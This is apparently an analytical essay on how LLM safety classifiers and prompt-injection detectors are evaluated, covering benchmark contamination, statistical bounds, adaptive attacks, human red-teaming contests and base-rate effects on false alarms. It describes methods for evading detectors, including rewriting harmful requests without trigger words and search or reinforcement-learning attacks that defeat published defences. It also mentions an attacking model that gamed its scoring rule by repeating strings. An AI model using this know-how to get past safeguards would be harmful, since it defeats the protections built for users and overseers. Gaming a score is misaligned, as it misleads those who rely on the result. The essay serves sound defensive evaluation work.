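A better explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Many public prompts ask outright for something harmful, whereas most of the new ones present the request as research or ordinary business. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attack styles that were expected to succeed. The new prompts are therefore both less familiar and better disguised than the public ones, and either difference could lower the detection rate.

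Familiarity alone also doesn't seem to explain how well classifiers detect public prompts. Averaged over all ten classifiers, 45.9% of the public jailbreaks collected from real users got through, compared with 7.8% to 24.4% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, a standard public benchmark, depending on the category. Both collections were available to anyone training a classifier. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on one or both, but across the ten classifiers, the style of the prompt clearly made a difference.

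Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one prompt from the "subtle adversarial" category, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has just died. Another new prompt asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign against it. A classifier whose policy covers weapons, malware and abuse has no obvious reason to flag either. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This is evidence that the annotators shared a standard, but the classifiers' developers may have had a different one.

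A cleaner test of contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. If detection fell on those too, memorisation would be the likely cause. Developers can also hold some attacks back from training, as Sharma and colleagues did with their classifiers. Without either check, Young's result is good evidence that a 91% score on public prompts doesn't carry over to differently written requests, but weak evidence about the cause of the drop.

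### Obvious words and near-copies

Public prompts may also be easy to detect because of their vocabulary. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many later benchmarks borrow from. They found an unusual number of "triggering cues", words and phrases with plainly bad connotations, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". They argue that people who want to avoid a safety system would rarely describe their plans this way.

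To test how much the cues mattered, they rewrote the requests without them, trying to keep the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten chat models. Another language model judged the answers. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if it was both unsafe and practical.

| Collection | Requests tested | Average attack success rate, original | Average attack success rate, rewritten |
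|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter developed their approach using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so the similar result on StrongREJECT suggests that the weakness isn't specific to those two benchmarks.

The study measured whether chat models refused and didn't test separate safety classifiers. A classifier trained on similar examples could easily have the same weakness, and the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed far more requests after another model rewrote them as stories. But the size of the effect in chat models isn't an estimate of its size in any classifier. The rewriting also changed more than the cues, so the cues may not account for the whole rise.

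The claim about how attackers write also needs some caution, because Golchin and Wetter support it with earlier literature on attacks rather than a sample of real malicious requests. Careless users presumably do write like this, so AdvBench could be a reasonable test of how a system handles them, even if it is a poor test for other users.

AdvBench's other problem is repetition. By one strict measure of similarity, more than 45% of its 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set. By a looser measure, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. Before running their own experiment, the researchers merged the near-copies, leaving 207 requests.

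Repeated items in a benchmark can raise or lower a classifier's detection rate. In a hypothetical test of 100 items, 60 are versions of one request, and the classifier catches all of them. The other 40 are all different, and it catches 20. The detection rate is 80% if every item counts, but 51% (21 of 41 distinct requests) if the 60 versions count as one.

### What sixty attacks can establish

Many curated tests are small, especially once divided by type of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its small, fast classifier detected 100% of the 60 attacks in which a program added meaningless text to a harmful request.

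A perfect score on 60 items doesn't mean that the classifier never misses. Let *m* be its true miss rate on attacks of this kind. If the test items are independent random draws, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* items is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

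upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 attacks the bound is 4.9%, so the result is compatible with a classifier that misses about one attack in 20. The same formula works for false alarms, and 3 divided by *n* approximates it.

| Errors observed | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 in 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 in 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 in 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 in 300 | 1.0% |
| 0 in 2,000 | 0.15% |

The top row applies to a single BELLS harm category, which has 30 direct harmful prompts. GPT-4 scored perfectly on weapons of mass destruction, but with so few prompts, it could still miss almost one such request in ten.

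These bounds hold only for items drawn in the same way as the test items. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the classifier's miss rate was at most 5% on one kind of attack. At the same threshold, 0.25, it caught none of 60 attacks of another kind, which hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure.

They then lowered the threshold to 0.03 and reported that the classifier caught all 60 attacks, with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. The earlier bounds don't apply to these results, because they hold only for a threshold fixed in advance, and the researchers chose this one after seeing how the same 60 attacks scored. So the results don't show that the classifier misses at most 5% of these attacks or flags at most 0.15% of harmless prompts. The detection rate was only 75% at a threshold of 0.04 and zero at 0.07, so a slightly different batch of attacks might have given a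 much worse result.

The reported numbers also conflict with one another. According to the paper, most of these attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below the 0.03 threshold that supposedly caught them. The paper also reports a precision of 95.2% at the higher threshold of 0.25, so some of the prompts flagged there were harmless. Lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms, so there can't have been zero at 0.03 unless the harmless prompts were different. The paper is therefore not strong evidence that the classifier raised zero false alarms in 2,000.

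Near-copies also weaken the bounds, because they are not independent draws. If a classifier flagged all 520 requests in AdvBench, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.6% on its miss rate. With the 207 requests left after Golchin and Wetter merged the near-copies, the bound would be 1.4%. The main test set for Reflex-Guard has a similar problem, since Ahmed and colleagues expanded 100 requests from JailbreakBench into 800 by translating them back and forth and substituting synonyms.

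### What fixed tests are good for

Curated tests are cheap to run, and anyone with the items can repeat them. Waibl and colleagues could run 33 systems on the same prompts, repeat the content-moderation test five times and report an interval for every rate. Hiring skilled people to attack each system would have cost far more. The attackers would also have got better with practice, so the last system would have faced a harder test than the first.

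Because the items stay the same, a developer can also see what a change to the classifier did by comparing results item by item. Suppose the old version flags 960 of 1,000 known attacks and the new version flags 965. The new version might catch 25 attacks that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one caught. The developer can examine each of those 20 regressions before releasing the new version.

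The same method can show which part of a system accounts for its detection rate. Reflex-Guard decodes encoded text before scoring it. When Ahmed and colleagues turned that step off, detection of 100 encoded attacks fell from 100% to 7%.

When a benchmark's items are fixed and public, developers can train on them. Mariaccia and colleagues withhold most of BELLS, partly to stop people gaming it and partly because the prompts could be misused. Waibl and colleagues release theirs only to people who request access. But withholding items makes their labels harder to check. For example, readers can question Young's refund example only because the paper prints it.

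A low detection rate on known attacks is often more informative than a high one, which is weak evidence about an attacker who will try something else. If a classifier misses a jailbreak that is already on the internet, anyone can copy it to get past the classifier, so the failure matters whatever new attacks people invent. LLM Guard's result on direct requests is worse still, because attackers wouldn't even need a jailbreak.

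## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the classifier

In an adaptive test, unlike a curated one, the attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the defence until something works or the budget runs out. Defences usually look far worse in these tests, but people misread these results too.

The attacker repeatedly proposes an attack, observes what the system does with it, scores how close it came to succeeding, and revises it. The restaurant owner who practises on his own web page does the same. In an automated attack, a language model can write each version while a second model or a formula scores it.

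Some of the adapting happens before the loop starts. A researcher reads how the defence works, decides which part to attack and chooses a score that fits that part. Without this preparation, an attack can go through hundreds of revisions and still be badly suited to the defence.

### An average and a maximum

A curated test estimates an average over a fixed population of attacks. An adaptive test looks for the attacks on which the defence fails.

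Let *g* be a harmful goal, such as obtaining working ransomware, and let *A*(*g*) be the set of all attacks on that goal that the threat model allows. Let *b*(*a*) be 1 if attack *a* obtains the harmful result and 0 if it doesn't. The two tests aim at different quantities:

curated test: the average of *b*(*a*) over attacks *a* drawn from *Q*

adaptive test: the average, over goals *g*, of the maximum of *b*(*a*) for *a* in *A*(*g*)

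The maximum is 1 if even one allowed attack works. Suppose there are 100 harmful goals, each with 1,000 possible wordings, and the classifier catches all but one wording of each. Its detection rate on a random sample of wordings is about 99.9%, but an attacker who can find the missed wording for each goal succeeds on all 100.

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) draws the same distinction for image classifiers, between expected risk and worst-case risk.

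Nobody can compute the maximum, because *A*(*g*) contains more texts than anyone could try. A search tries some of them and keeps the best, so its success rate is a lower bound on the true rate, as *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) points out for image classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) warns that developers can end up building defences that beat the usual search without removing the weakness. Using a different kind of search, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

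The measured success rate also depends on how testers combine the results of several attacks. Suppose one attack works on requests 1 to 4 out of ten and another works on requests 5 to 8. The best single attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the requests. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting every request on which at least one attack works, since a real attacker doesn't have to stick to one method.

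Comparing two defences is harder in an adaptive test because each one faces different attacks. Testers can at least keep the attacker's goals, search method and budget the same for every defence. This lets them rank the defences by how well they resist that search, but the ranking might be different against a better attacker.

### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a photo that still looks like a cat but gets the label "truck". By 2017, several groups had built detectors for such images.

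Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. One detector caught 98.5% of the unadapted attacks on images of handwritten digits. The adapted attack succeeded every time and altered the images only about 10% more.

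Another detector seemed to work because of a quirk in the data. A black border surrounds the digits, and typical attacks changed a few pixels in it. The detector was picking up those pixels, so an attacker only had to avoid changing the border to evade detection. Some products in BELLS similarly relied on the jailbreak template.

One detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers disagree. It caught 75% of attacks on images of digits that weren't adapted to it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector and the classifier together, the detector still caught 60%. They then worked out that their scoring formula gave the search little guidance, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first joint attack, they could have reported that the detector held up fairly well against an attacker with full knowledge.

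They still thought this defence was the best of the ten. Successful attacks had to alter the digits enough that a person might begin to notice. On small colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as before, though they were still invisible. An adaptive test can therefore show that a defence makes attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose creators all claimed they could withstand attackers with full access. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, sometimes by accident. The standard search follows gradients, so it stalled even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers found other ways to estimate a search direction and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of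 the remaining two kept generating new attacks during training and trained its classifier on them. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the researchers' experiments didn't contradict its creators' claims.

After this, adaptive testing became normal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose creators tested them adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked 13 recent defences, most of which had already been tested adaptively, and got around every one.

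Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each needs careful tuning to its target. They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences would fail. It does show that a claim of adaptive testing can be very weak evidence that a defence works.

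### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues repeated this kind of test for language models, using 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Type | How it is meant to work | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks untrusted text or adds instructions to the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
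| Training | Trains the model itself to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Detection | Uses a separate classifier to flag attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

They used four families of attack, though not all four on every defence:

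- *Gradient methods* use gradients to choose which words to change. The researchers tried these only on RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well. The attacking model also got the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- *Search* keeps a pool of promising attempts and asks a language model to improve on them. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the search.
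- *Human red teaming* took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates above 90% under at least one of these methods. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% on a fixed test to 96% under search. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time against reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested the four detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI assistant reads material that may contain planted instructions. They ran the search on 80 scenarios, with up to 800 queries in each. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with the search.

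| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can overstate a detector's protection. With Gemini, it stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PromptGuard and Model Armor did little better than no detector even in the fixed test, so that test was enough to show their weakness.

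The fixed attack says nothing about any detector paired with GPT-5 Mini, because it never worked on that model in the first place.

With 80 scenarios, chance alone could move PIGuard's 71% by about 10 points either way, so small differences in the table don't mean much. Protect AI's 81% doesn't necessarily show that using the detector is worse than having none, because the researchers left out some tasks whose data the detector mistook for an attack. PIGuard had a better result, but with it in place, Gemini's score for completing AgentDojo's tasks fell from 74% to 39%.

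### Why 90% is not a miss rate

It would be easy to read these results as saying that the detectors miss 90% of attacks. That isn't what the researchers measured.

A scenario counted as a success if any attempt in it worked. Against Model Armor with Gemini, the search typically needed 22 queries to get its first success (the median over the scenarios it won). If every query had the same chance of working, that would correspond to a chance of about 3% per query:

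1 − 0.5^(1/22) ≈ 0.031

The search improved as it went, so later queries were more likely to work, and 3% is only a rough guide. Still, a detector that lets through only a small share of individual attempts could fail in 90% of scenarios against an attacker who keeps trying.

The search also received feedback that few real attackers would get, namely whether the detector flagged each attempt and with what confidence score.

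All four detectors were used to catch prompt injection, so the results don't directly measure classifiers that look for requests about weapons or malware. Three of the four are small classifiers built from the same older kind of language model. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors in general share the weaknesses of other neural networks, and the image results support this. But the effort needed to exploit those weaknesses could vary a great deal between classifiers.

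The results give reason to expect similar failures beyond these four products. Many of the successful injections weren't obviously malicious and didn't openly try to override the user. A detector that reads such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of harmless text. More training on known attacks wouldn't fix this.

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers, but the paper's figures support this much better for some detectors than for others. On Llama 3.3 70B, PIGuard cut the success of the fixed attack from 35% to 1%, while none of the other three detectors brought it below 31%. A single attack template is a narrow test of what unsophisticated attackers do, so these results are only weak evidence about the other three detectors, though they aren't encouraging.

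### People against the program

The objection about detector scores applies only in part to the human competition, because the interface didn't show participants the detector's confidence. Participants also weren't told whether a defence was in place. They still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, but they had more feedback than most real injectors, since they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions and learned whether each attempt had worked.

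At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted, although it is often taken to mean that people are better attackers than programs. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the program had a single run without restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

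Success rates in the same competition are much lower when measured per submission. In the PromptGuard challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind the detector. Without PromptGuard, the range was 0.6% to 9.3%. The detector seems unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each extra success would raise the rate.

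So the same competition supports both "people always got through" and "most attempts failed". The first finding is more relevant to someone worried about a determined group. The second is closer to what a developer needs to know about a typical attempt, although it too comes from people competing for money. Bug bounties, such as those for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, raise the same question about what to count.

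### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack shows that the defence can be beaten in the scenario tested. A failed search is much harder to interpret, because either the defence has no weakness that an attacker could exploit under the threat model, or the search wasn't good enough to find one.

The 29 shared scenarios show how likely the second possibility can be. The program's search failed in nine of them, but people broke the defence in all nine. The search was strong, with hundreds of queries per scenario and experienced researchers behind it.

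Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change someone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the defence is breakable, and let *r* be the probability that the search succeeds if it is. After a failed search,

P(breakable | search failed) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that a new defence is breakable. That figure and the first and last values of *r* in the table are invented for illustration.

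| Chance that the search finds an existing weakness (*r*) | Probability that the defence is breakable after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 69% | 74% |
| 99% | 8% |

A failed search by a weak attacker barely changes the probability that the classifier has a weakness. Even after a failed search as good as the one in the shared scenarios, that probability is about three in four. A failure is strong evidence against a weakness only if the search would almost certainly have found one, so readers can't judge how much a reported failure shows without evidence about *r*.

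*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The test slightly modifies the defended classifier so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack can't break the modified classifier, its failure on the real one isn't evidence of robustness. Of 13 published defences, 11 had relied on attacks that failed this test, while stronger attacks that did break the defences passed it.

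Testers could do something similar with a safety classifier by training a copy with a deliberate blind spot and checking whether the red team finds it. This would be less conclusive than the image version, because a planted blind spot may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. It would still show if the red team's search couldn't find anything.

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an ordinary test can also show that something is wrong with the search: random guessing beats it, it does worse with full access than with limited access, or giving it much more freedom doesn't help. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) lists six ways in which gradient-based attacks can fail, two of them previously unknown, and offers a method for automatically detecting misleading evaluations.

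*SelfGrader* (2026) reports a result that needs such checks. Its classifier faced a search for a string of text that, when added to a known jailbreak, would make the classifier allow it. The attack success rate was 0.00%. This is evidence that the classifier resists this particular search, which only added text to the end of prompts the classifier could already recognise. An attacker who can rewrite the whole request has many more options. The classifier also held up against three broader automated attacks. One of them got past Prompt Guard 93% of the time, so its failure here is more informative than the 0.00% result alone.

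Failures by the attacking model can also make a test easier. *ADVERSA* (2026) trained a language model to conduct jailbreaks over several turns, but the model sometimes drifted off its goal or refused to attack. Its refusals used up three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini, so Gemini faced an easier test than the other targets did. The experiment was tiny, with one conversation for each combination of goal and target, but anyone who uses a single attacking model could have the same problem without noticing.

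The result of a failed search for attacks can also become outdated. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models attack success as a function of the gap in general ability between the attacking model and its target, assuming that a stronger attacker does at least as well as a weaker one. If that assumption holds, a developer who leaves a system unchanged should expect its old test results to become too optimistic as better attacking models come out.

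### Replies and newer tests

Several papers from 2026 used weaker attackers than Nasr and colleagues did, which helps show how much the results depend on the attacker's advantages. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Its adaptive attackers watched the defended system run and revised their injections accordingly. They succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including these three. This is lower than the earlier figures, but the weaker feedback may not be the reason, because the model and the attacks were also different. The paper also introduced a competing defence, which created an incentive to make the older ones look bad.

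*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a more favourable result for its own guard, SkillSonar, which protects AI agents that use add-on skills. The researchers ran the same attack-generation process first without a guard and then against the finished guard, allowing three rounds of revision each time. The guard reduced attack success from 43.3% to 8.3% in one risk category, privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another, specification integrity. Holding the attacker's effort constant is a good way to measure what the guard adds. But three revisions is few compared with the 46 queries that the search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed for its first success against PIGuard with Gemini.

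In most adaptive tests, only the attacker learns from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) makes this explicit in a benchmark of 21 scenarios. A language model attacks over several rounds and changes its approach after seeing earlier responses, while the defending model treats every round as a new conversation. When only the first turn counts, the attackers succeed 0–1% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would think the defenders almost perfect. A company running a real service can remember earlier attempts and suspend accounts, so testing a defender without memory underestimates how well such a service can defend itself.

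Nasr and colleagues also excluded systems in which the assistant decides on all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because planted instructions couldn't change the plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack was bound to fail. They point out that such systems work only for some tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. The exclusion was sensible for their purpose, but it means that the failure of all 12 defences they tested doesn't show that every defence would fail.

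Other critics question whether the successes are real. An automated attacker will exploit a bad scoring rule as readily as a bad defence. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model learned that repeating a string many times made the target likely to repeat it too, which earned a high score without testing the defence. The human competition also had scoring errors, and the organisers brought in judges to hear appeals. The lower bound from a search is reliable only if somebody has checked that its successes are real.

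*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harmfulness to identical model answers and found that the choice of method and cut-off changed which model looked safer in one comparison. The experiments covered only two models and one set of prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find similar problems at every stage of testing, including small datasets and unreliable automated judges, and argue that these problems sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

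A stronger attacker doesn't fix every flaw in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an error that better attacks wouldn't have exposed, because it comes from what the defence reads during scoring. The researchers kept the attack, the prompts, the defence and the judge the same and changed only the text that filled one internal slot. With one choice of text, the defence had a statistically significant benefit in three of four conditions, and with another it had none.

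## False alarms, thresholds and the rarity of harmful traffic

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. A classifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% on any test, curated or adaptive, but it would make the AI system behind it useless because no request would get an answer.

Harmless test items are just as useful when the detection rate is zero. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes two text-only classifiers that flagged none of 100 harmful requests sent as images. They also flagged none of 200 harmless requests, including 100 deliberately difficult ones. The classifiers gave the same answer every time because the images never reached them. Testers who sent only harmful requests would probably have blamed the zero detection rate on the classifiers' accuracy.

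### Moving the threshold

Catching more harmful items by lowering the threshold can cost a great many false alarms, as in this invented example.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A developer could truthfully say that this classifier detects 99%, 95% or 70% of harmful items, depending on the threshold. Raising detection from 95% to 99% produces ten times as many false alarms.

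A language model used as a classifier usually outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to one fixed operating point with no obvious threshold to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for local linguistic contexts, uses the probability of the model's first token as a score, so testers can see how the same model would have performed at other thresholds.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that every detector's curve includes the points where it flags nothing and where it flags everything. He gives the example of identifying clowns by their big red noses, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

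Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It is convenient for comparing classifiers because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But it averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 30% or 60% that few developers would accept.

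Suppose every jailbreak of a certain kind scores higher than 93% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 7%. The AUROC for that kind is then 0.93. If the developer tolerates false alarms on up to 5% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of all these jailbreaks, and the classifier catches none of them. If the developer tolerates up to 8%, the classifier can catch them all.

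In Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues' *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one kind of jailbreak. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

A detection rate is more useful when it is reported at the threshold that meets a false-positive budget chosen in advance, such as 1%. For a budget α, the threshold is the score that a fraction α of harmless calibration prompts exceed. Two classifiers can then be compared directly if they meet the same budget on the same prompts.

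### When almost all traffic is harmless

How small the false-alarm budget needs to be depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful. Axelsson worked this out for intrusion detection systems, which look for break-ins in a computer network's activity records.

Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Harmful items that the classifier flags make up a share π*d* of all traffic, and acceptable items that it flags make up (1 − π)*f*. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, follows from Bayes' rule:

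precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose an AI system handles one million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges. On average, it catches 9.5 of the ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it also raises about 3,800 false alarms, so its precision is 0.25%. With a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and its precision is 1.9%. Both rates come from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but they are only stand-ins for false-positive rates, because Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% as an increase in refusals and Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% as a flag rate.

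Better detection would barely improve precision. If the classifier with a 0.05% false-positive rate caught all ten harmful exchanges, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 3.7%.

The base rate of ten in a million is invented. A developer rarely knows the true rate, so the next table varies it while keeping the detection rate at 95%.

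| Base rate | Precision at 0.38% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a system that detected every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detected only 70%, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed break-ins, limit how useful such a system can be. (He calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", which is easy to confuse with the detection rate itself.)

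He worried mainly about the person who has to respond to the alarms. In the later journal version, which Beznosov (2012) reproduces in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, he suggests that most operators will have completely lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false.

The same arithmetic applies to other detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that check the citations in research papers. With a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. The paper also points out that the base rate doesn't affect which tool has the higher precision. Dividing the harmful share of flagged items by the harmless share shows why:

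precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × *d* / *f*

The base rate multiplies *d* / *f* by the same amount for every tool, so the tool with the highest *d* / *f* always ranks first, though it may still be too imprecise to use.

Almost all the exchanges that the classifier lets through are harmless, mostly because harm is rare. In the million-exchange example, 99.99995% of the unflagged exchanges are harmless, but the figure would be 99.999% without any classifier.

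Low precision doesn't by itself mean that a developer should raise the threshold, because a miss may cost far more than a false alarm. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, apply a standard rule from decision theory. Let ρ be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Blocking an item minimises expected cost when

P(harmful) ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If the developer knows only that the classifier flagged an exchange, the probability that the exchange is harmful is the classifier's precision. At a precision of 0.25%, blocking makes sense if a miss does at least 400 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 1.9%, about 53 times is enough. Missing a request that could help someone build a biological weapon seems easily harmful enough to justify blocking at either precision, while missing a request for an insulting joke probably isn't harmful enough at either.

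### Why F1 doesn't carry over

Many comparisons of classifiers report F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The two classifiers below are invented.

| Classifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1, half of items harmful | F1, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
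| A | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| B | 70% | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Classifier A scores very well on a balanced test and very badly on traffic where harm is rare, although its error rates are the same in both. The ranking of the two classifiers also reverses, so someone who picked the winner of a balanced benchmark would have picked the classifier that scores worse on live traffic by the same measure.

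Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses average F1 as its headline measure. The company partnered with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are among those tested, on the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. Each classifier labelled 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the average gives each dataset equal weight.

The datasets contain very different proportions of harmful prompts. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users of a public chatbot, are toxic. In XSTest, a hand-written set, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. Because of this difference alone, a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both datasets would have an F1 of 0.73 on ToxicChat and 0.94 on XSTest.

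Artificial Analysis also publishes the detection rate and the share of safe prompts allowed, which is one minus the false-positive rate. These are more useful than the headline score because a developer can combine them with its own estimated base rate. But XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. If a classifier flagged none of them, its false-positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean about 12,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

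### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

A false-positive budget holds only if the harmless prompts used to set the threshold resemble those users send. *Beyond AUROC* tests this on five jailbreak detectors. Four of them (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use signals from inside a language model, such as its activations. The fifth uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five with four small, openly available chat models and 12 families of published jailbreaks.

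They first set each threshold to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless messages from real users, 500 from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, a similar collection. On both collections, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had a false positive rate above 5%. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat messages, depending on the chat model.

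With only 200 prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, so some error is inevitable. The researchers calculated that chance could plausibly account for false-alarm rates up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt. Dolly was an especially poor choice for MTK and the linear probe, because both also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Other Dolly prompts then got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold.

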